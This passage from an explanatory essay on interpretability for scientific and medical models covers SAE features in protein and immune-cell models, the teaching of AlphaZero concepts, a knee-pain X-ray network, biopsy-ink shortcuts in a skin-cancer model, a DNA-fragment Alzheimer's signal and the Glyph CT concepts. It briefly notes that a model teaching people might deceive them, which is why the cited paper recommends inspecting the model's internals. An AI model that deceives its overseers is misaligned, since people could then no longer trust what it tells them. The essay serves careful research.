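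The 491 missing labels all belong to categories that CATH already has, and the consistent structures found by the 615 features may have had names for decades. Neither number therefore shows that protein models have discovered hundreds of new concepts. The table separates these possibilities.

| What is missing | Example | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A label on one protein, for a listed concept | The unlabelled Nudix box | Correct the label and leave the inventory alone |
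| A list entry, for a concept that biologists can name | A repeating coil called a hexapeptide beta helix, which one feature detects and Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate | Add the existing name and definition |
| A name | Possibly some of the patterns that Silberg and colleagues found within known domains, which are finer than the databases' categories | Collect examples, write a definition and test whether biologists can apply it |

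Missing labels also make a good feature appear to produce false positives, so a team should check a sample of these before concluding that the feature represents something else.

There is much less evidence for concepts that have no name. Simon and Zou say that they may have recovered new motifs, but the examples they describe in detail involve patterns that biologists recognise. Their steering test also used a known pattern. Collagen, the main protein in skin and tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Strengthening certain features on one glycine made the model more likely to predict another three positions along. This is good evidence that those features affect the model's output, which a database match can't show.

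*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The features associated with high heat resistance marked both known stabilising factors, such as chemical bonds between parts of the chain, and amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. These amino acids are only candidates for now, but they are useful because a laboratory can change one and measure the melting temperature. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also presents such features as a source of hypotheses.

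### An immunologist reads the features

Experts can look directly at a chess position or a protein's structure, but a cell's gene activity is a list of thousands of numbers. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) had to make such lists readable before an expert could interpret anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on scGPT and scVI, two models of gene activity in single cells, using data from 592,317 immune cells.

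For each feature, they took the ten cells where it was most active. They paired each one with the three most similar cells in which the feature was silent, and copied one gene's value at a time from the silent cell into the active one. A gene's score is

(feature's activity in the original cell) − (activity after replacing that gene)

If replacing a gene's value lowers the activity from 0.8 to 0.3, the gene scores 0.5. The silent cells work like near misses in a contrast set. Genes that are merely common in that type of cell tend to have similar values in the active and silent cells, so they score low.

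An immunologist then examined 20 randomly chosen features and 20 neurons from each model, without knowing which were which. An interactive page showed the highest-scoring genes for each one, with descriptions of the genes. The immunologist, who could also consult outside sources, answered questions about whether the genes made sense together. In both models, the features were easier to interpret than the neurons.

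One scGPT feature depended on genes that build the tough outer layers of skin, and the expert labelled it accordingly. Another combined genes for displaying foreign molecules on a cell's surface with genes typical of macrophages, the cells that swallow and digest invading microbes. The expert labelled this one "presentation of exogenous peptides by myeloid antigen-presenting cells".

Claye and colleagues also had software label the features using terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological processes. The software labelled one scVI feature "positive regulation of immune response". The immunologist thought its genes indicated plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a rare type of immune cell, though some of the genes didn't fit. The immunologist's label is far more specific, so it is easier to prove wrong.

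The catalogue also has large gaps. It lists no biological process for 270 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT takes as input, or for 5,113 of the 8,000 that scVI takes. Claye and colleagues compare relying on the catalogue to searching under a streetlight, because it favours what biologists have already studied.

Neither the expert nor the software could interpret nearly half of the features. The researchers suggest that some of these may lie beyond current biological knowledge. Others may be noise, or may mean something to a specialist in another field. Only one immunologist interpreted the features, so the study can't show whether a second would have chosen the same labels. Dermatologists' experience with their own list suggests that the labels might have differed.

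Repeating the extraction on other data can help separate noise from unfamiliar biology. Claye and colleagues trained new autoencoders on a second collection of immune cells and found that some features closely matched features from the first. In one pair, the two features shared none of their ten most important genes, but those genes came from the same family. A feature that experts can't interpret deserves more of their time if it appears in both collections than if it appears in only one. It could still come from something the two collections have in common other than biology, such as the way laboratories prepare cells.

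### Teaching a concept, and failing to

The immunologist had to recognise familiar concepts, while the grandmasters had to learn new ones. To be taught a concept, a learner must already be close to understanding it. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what people can do alone and what they can do with guidance. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because AlphaZero's ideas might fall within that zone for them. A club player shown the same queen sacrifice might learn that AlphaZero sometimes gives up its queen, but not why.

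The examples used to teach a concept must have that concept in common and little else, and there must be enough of them. Four puzzles per concept is very few. The test must use new cases, because a player can remember a solution without understanding it. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so that they could learn from its replies why a natural move fails.

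*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes having a language model do the teaching. The model would keep track of what the learner knows, introduce a new word for the concept, choose puzzles at the right level and answer questions. The paper doesn't test this proposal, and it acknowledges the weaknesses. Every learner would have a different conversation, which makes results hard to compare. The method also depends on the model cooperating, so the paper recommends examining the model's internals directly when the stakes are high or the model might deceive. A fluent teacher could leave learners with only a feeling of understanding, so here too they need to be tested on unseen cases.

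Grandmasters didn't improve on five of the AlphaZero concepts. Those concepts might be too hard for people to learn, might have needed forty examples instead of four, or might not be coherent concepts at all, and the results can't show which. A concept that nobody learns may still be useful to the model. Keeping only the concepts people can learn removes sound ones that are hard to teach along with spurious ones, which leaves a biased sample of the concepts AlphaZero uses. That is fine for teaching chess, but a team that wants to know everything a medical model relies on should also keep the concepts people failed to learn.

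Such a team could record the concept under a number, with its direction and clearest examples, and measure how much the model's answers change when the concept is removed. It could also check the concept against facts that don't depend on anyone understanding it, as doctors can check a finding against what later happened to the patients. But it would lose the expert's ability to notice when the concept doesn't apply. A radiologist can discount narrowing caused by the angle of the X-ray beam, but nobody can make that kind of correction for a concept known only by a number. Kim and colleagues worry that people's understanding will fall further behind as models improve, and want people to start learning from the models while the models still cooperate and people can still understand most of what the models have learned.

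## How can a valid unlisted concept be told from a shortcut?

A team that finds an unlisted concept in a model still has to decide whether to trust it, and they can't decide that from a completeness score or the model's accuracy. This is especially hard in biology. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Biologists* that any fluent reader can check a language model's grammar, but the rules behind protein and DNA sequences are largely unknown, so it is difficult to tell whether a biological model has learned general principles or a shortcut.

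Training on experts' own labels makes the problem worse. Suppose radiologists grade 100 knees as mild, and 20 of those knees have painful damage that the grading scale ignores. If a model detects the damage and grades those 20 knees as severe, the labels count all 20 grades as errors, and further training will train the model not to do this. Showing that experts missed something therefore requires a target that they didn't supply.

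### Predicting pain instead of grades

In 2021, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other American institutions used such a target for knees. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, and the gap hardly shrinks when researchers compare patients whose X-rays have the same grade on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade could leave out something inside the knee. The scale dates from 1957, and its designers developed it on white British patients.

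The team used knee X-rays of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection that supplied the ten-finding inventory. They trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee on a 100-point scale. As a side task, the network predicted the radiologists' grade and 18 other findings, which the team hoped would guide it towards medically meaningful features. They then tested it on 1,295 people whose X-rays were not used in training.

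| Adjusting for | Racial gap that remains | Share of racial gap explained | Share of income gap explained | Share of education gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | – | – | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network's predicted pain | 6.1 points | 43% | 32% | 30% |

A network that perfectly copied the radiologists' grades would have explained 9% of the racial gap in pain, the same as the grades themselves. To check its software, the team trained the same kind of network to predict grades, and it reproduced them well (r² = 0.87). Measuring that network's agreement with experts would not have shown that their grades miss some of the pain. Among the 22% of observations with an MRI, radiologists' scores of these more detailed scans explained 2% of the racial gap, while the network trained to predict pain explained 52% using ordinary X-rays.

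### What the pain study ruled out

To test whether the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade only because its scale was finer, the team sorted the network's predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades. The grouped predictions still predicted pain better than the grade did (r² of 0.15 against 0.10), and they matched the radiologists' grades for only 49% of knees.

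The network also didn't seem to be giving new weights to familiar findings. The grade and the 18 other findings together explained 73% of the variation in its predictions, but when the team added all of them to a regression, the coefficient on predicted pain barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.95. However, the Osteoarthritis Initiative scored most of the detailed findings only for people who had osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some point in the study, and the team entered these findings as absent for everyone else. A small bone spur in the painful knee of someone without osteoarthritis would therefore look like something new, even if any radiologist could have seen it.

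The team also checked for shortcuts. The coefficient fell only to 0.77 when they controlled for recruitment site, age, sex, body mass index, past injuries and several other facts about the patient. They then trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, it explained 31% of the racial gap at the new site, compared with 7% for the grade. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose prediction was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

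The most worrying shortcut is race, because a network that could recognise race from an X-ray could use it to predict pain. The team replied that the network's predictions still tracked pain after controlling for race, income and education, and that they predicted pain better than the grade did within every group. Those checks show that the network does more than recognise race, but the 43% could still be too high. For example, a model could measure real damage and then add 3 points of predicted pain for every Black patient. The added points would not change how it ranked patients within each group, so it would pass both checks, but adjusting for its predictions would remove about 3 extra points of the gap.

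An experiment that the team ran for another purpose gives better evidence. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could hardly have learned to add points for being Black. It still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team reasonably credits this difference to the diversity of the training data, but some of the difference could come from recognising race. A fifth is therefore a safer estimate than 43% for the share of the gap that the knee itself explains.

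The team could not say which features the network used. When they covered one part of an X-ray at a time, covering the joint space and its surroundings changed the prediction most, but the listed findings are in that area too. The network may even detect an effect of pain. Someone with a sore knee may put less weight on it during the X-ray, which could change how the joint looks at every site and in every group. The network also predicts individual patients' pain poorly, since it explained only 16% of the variation in pain.

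### Ink marks, faces and scalps

The pain study found a useful signal that nobody could name. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead tested thousands of named concepts at once in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They asked OpenFlamingo, a family of open models that accept images and text, whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. Their method has four steps.

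1. A separate model that matches images with text scores each image against as many as 20,000 common English words, plus terms from the dermatologists' list described earlier.
2. For each word, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights predicts those scores from OpenFlamingo's activations. The weights give the word's direction.
3. The researchers calculate how fast the log-probability of "malignant" rises along each direction, and average this over the images. Unlike a TCAV score, the average takes account of the size of the effect as well as its sign.
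4. They repeat the procedure on resampled sets of images and keep the words whose average effect differs from zero, after correcting for the number of words tested.

As with TCAV, a trivially small effect can pass the last step if researchers repeat the procedure often enough, so Janizek and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses to test.

They first tested their method on models known to depend on certain features. They trained OpenFlamingo on simple shapes, where one feature always accompanied a positive label and another usually accompanied a negative one. In the images used for the analysis, the second feature usually appeared with positive labels instead. The trained model should still count that feature against a positive answer. Their method got this right in 92% of the trained models, compared with 18% for a method that looks only at which features accompany which answers. In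 a separate experiment, their method failed on features defined by position, such as left versus right.

On skin images, two of the terms that raised the predicted chance of cancer were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding in the skin). The images that scored highest on both terms showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy. The model was using evidence that a doctor had already found the lesion suspicious. Because the method labeled the ink "purpura/petechiae", a dermatologist reading the results could easily have accepted it as a clinical sign.

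To confirm this, Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of bare skin and drew four purple dots on each. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" on dark skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on light skin only when it had none. The ranking of concepts had predicted this pattern.

In another version of the model, the words "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the predicted chance of cancer. The top images showed faces and scalps, and generated pictures with those backgrounds got lower predictions than pictures of plain skin. Janizek and colleagues describe this as a lower prediction for identical lesions, but according to their methods section the generated skin had no lesions, so the test shows only that the background affects the prediction. Body site is relevant to skin cancer, but cancers are common on skin that gets a lot of sun, such as the face,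 and the model lowers its prediction when it detects a face.

They also tried the method on chest X-rays, where one of the top words was "wiring", which corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Here they looked only at the highest-scoring images and didn't add or remove any wires, so the evidence for this shortcut is weaker than for the ink.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

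A signal is much harder to judge when nobody can recognise it by looking. In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported such a signal in blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes their work on Pleiades, a model Prima Mente built to read the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the bloodstream. Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, with training data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease.

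Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical tag on DNA, so the companies expected methylation to matter most. Probes could detect both methylation and fragment length in the model. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

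To test the idea without the large model, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were most consistently useful in the training data. A logistic regression on those 11 had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA.

| Simple classifier | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
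| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the other measures. The estimates favour fragment length, but the intervals overlap too much to establish this with a sample of only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, a single patient scoring below all the healthy people instead of above them would lower the AUC by 0.08.

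The OPTIMA cohort is also not fully independent of the training cohort. OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, so both sets of volunteers come from research in the same city. But the cohorts differ in the participants' ages and the method of diagnosis, and perhaps in how staff collected and sequenced the samples, so OPTIMA still provides a real but small test.

Sample handling is the most obvious possible shortcut. When blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells break down and release long pieces of DNA. If staff handled patients' blood differently from healthy volunteers' blood in both cohorts, fragment length would predict the diagnosis without reflecting the disease. The researchers ranked the regions within each person on each measure, which cancels a change that affects every region equally but not one that affects some more than others.

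They also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease. Its AUC was 0.51, which they suggest may mean that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of how staff handled the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder or an artefact of data collection, and says that larger studies are under way. It is less careful in its marketing. Its customer story about Prima Mente, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, presents the finding as a success for the platform Goodfire sells and mentions Prima Mente's hope of regulatory approval. Both companies would benefit if the signal were real, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another by either company.

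### Adjusting for confounders with Glyph

A larger study can adjust for many possible confounders at once. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used data from 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. They trained sparse autoencoders on representations of the scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results, which gave 4,285 features. They then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses that first appeared in a patient's records one to four years later. Of the 604,185 pairs of feature and diagnosis, 4,463 passed a strict correction for multiple testing. These pairs involved 397 features, which the paper calls concepts.

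Of the 4,463 associations, 69% also held in other patients at the same hospital and 74% held at a community hospital. At the Mayo Clinic, where the researchers tested only the scan and report concepts, the figure was 55%. But replication can't rule out a confounder that exists everywhere. For example, fluid in the abdomen (ascites) predicts liver cancer at every hospital because scarring of the liver leads to both.

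To adjust for such causes, Holland and colleagues fitted

log-odds of disease = θ × concept + *r*(confounders)

where *r* can be any function that a set of decision trees can learn. The procedure, called double machine learning, also predicts the concept from the confounders and estimates θ from the part that it couldn't predict. If ascites predicts cancer only because of scarring, patients with more fluid than their scarring would suggest should get cancer no more often than others, and θ should be close to 0. The confounders were age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol use and smoking, plus up to ten other concepts that predicted the same disease.

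Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (27%) remained. Ascites lost 54 of its 68 associations. Signs of a scarred liver kept six of their nine associations with liver disease, as a doctor would expect.

The procedure can leave out the confounders that matter most. It excludes anything whose correlation with the concept is 0.35 or more, to avoid adjusting for near-copies of the concept or for its consequences, but strong confounders also tend to be strongly correlated with the concept. For example, an enlarged spleen predicted later liver cancer even after the automatic adjustment, which had omitted liver disease because its correlation with an enlarged spleen was 0.46. The link weakened when the researchers added cirrhosis and other liver findings to the adjustment. They chose the cut-off by inspecting examples and report that the results depend on it. They also treated repeat scans of the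 same patient as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

I87, a pattern in the scans that nobody has been able to name, predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses before adjustment and 52 after it, more than any other concept. Covering parts of the scans from 15 patients showed that it depends mainly on the liver, the spleen, the first part of the small intestine and the nearby veins. It was more common in people who had had their gallbladder removed, but it still predicted disease when the researchers took that into account. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be an unrecognised sign of disease throughout the body.

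Its breadth is also a reason for caution. The 52 remaining diagnoses cover all 11 groups of disease in the study, as one would expect from a general sign of being ill, or of seeing doctors often enough to receive many diagnoses. By contrast, a laboratory pattern for impaired kidney function predicted seven diagnoses, all of them kidney problems, and six of these remained after adjustment. Such a narrow profile is easier to explain by a particular mechanism.

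### Five tests

These studies suggest five tests, each covering something the others can miss. A signal that disappears at another site probably came from local habits. One that disappears after adjustment for other variables was a proxy for them. Checking the signal against an outcome that experts didn't label can show whether it adds to what they already know. Altering the signal shows whether the model uses it, and a mechanism explains why the signal should be predictive.

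| Test | Knee-pain network | Ink on skin | DNA fragment length | Pattern I87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold at other sites? | Yes, at all five sites in turn | Not tested | Perhaps, in 25 people | 73 to 93 of 96 associations held, before adjustment |
| Does it survive adjustment? | Mostly, though race may inflate the result | Not tested | The training groups were similar in age and sex, but little else is known | 52 of 96 associations did |
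| Does it predict an outcome independent of expert labels? | Yes, pain that patients reported | No evidence that it does | Partly, since the training labels were clinical diagnoses | Partly, since doctors made the later diagnoses |
| Does altering it change the answer? | Covering the joint does, but nobody has isolated the feature | Yes | Not tested directly | No diagnostic model to test |
| Is there a plausible mechanism? | Yes, damage in the joint, but an effect of pain is possible too | Yes, and it shows that the ink is a shortcut | Yes, but sample handling is another | None yet |

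Adding up the passes would be a mistake, because a shortcut could pass several tests. The ink passes the alteration test more clearly than anything else in the table, because that test shows only that the model relies on the signal. It might well pass at other hospitals too, wherever doctors mark lesions before a biopsy. It could also predict biopsy results, since doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them. The ink is a shortcut because it comes from the doctor's suspicion and not from the lesion.

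So the mechanism test has to check whether the signal is present before anyone suspects the disease. Researchers could check this for ink by using photographs of lesions taken before a doctor has marked them, as they do for chest drains by using untreated patients. For fragment length, a laboratory could take blood from people with memory complaints before they are diagnosed, process every sample in the same way, and wait to see who develops Alzheimer's.

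On present evidence, the knee-pain network has probably found something valid, though its name and exact size are unknown. The ink is a shortcut. Fragment length and I87 could be either, so it is better to study them further than to put them on a list.

### Extending the list, revising a definition or correcting the model

If a signal is valid and experts can learn to recognise it, it belongs on the list. Another scan pattern from Glyph, I76, which predicted later sepsis, is a good candidate. A language model couldn't describe it from the radiologists' reports because they didn't consistently mention it. When radiologists looked at the scans, they saw severely swollen loops of bowel full of fluid, which are easy to define and illustrate. The knee-pain signal isn't ready for this step, but a team could show radiologists pairs of knees with the same grade, one with high predicted pain and one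 with low, and ask what differs.

Sometimes the concept is already listed but its definition needs to change. The definition of "purpura/petechiae" should say that ink doesn't count, and its contrast set should include inked skin among the negatives. A larger revision would change which knees count as severe. The pain study simulated replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's prediction in a rule for who might be considered for knee replacement, and the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The team didn't observe any surgical decisions or their results, so a trial should show that the additional patients benefit from surgery before anyone changes the definition.

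When a concept is a shortcut, developers should correct the model and leave the list of concepts unchanged. To correct a reliance on ink, they could remove the marks from the images or train on images in which benign lesions are marked as often as malignant ones. They should then repeat the purple-dot test for every skin tone and every prompt they intend to use, because whether OpenFlamingo relied on ink on light skin depended on the examples in the prompt.
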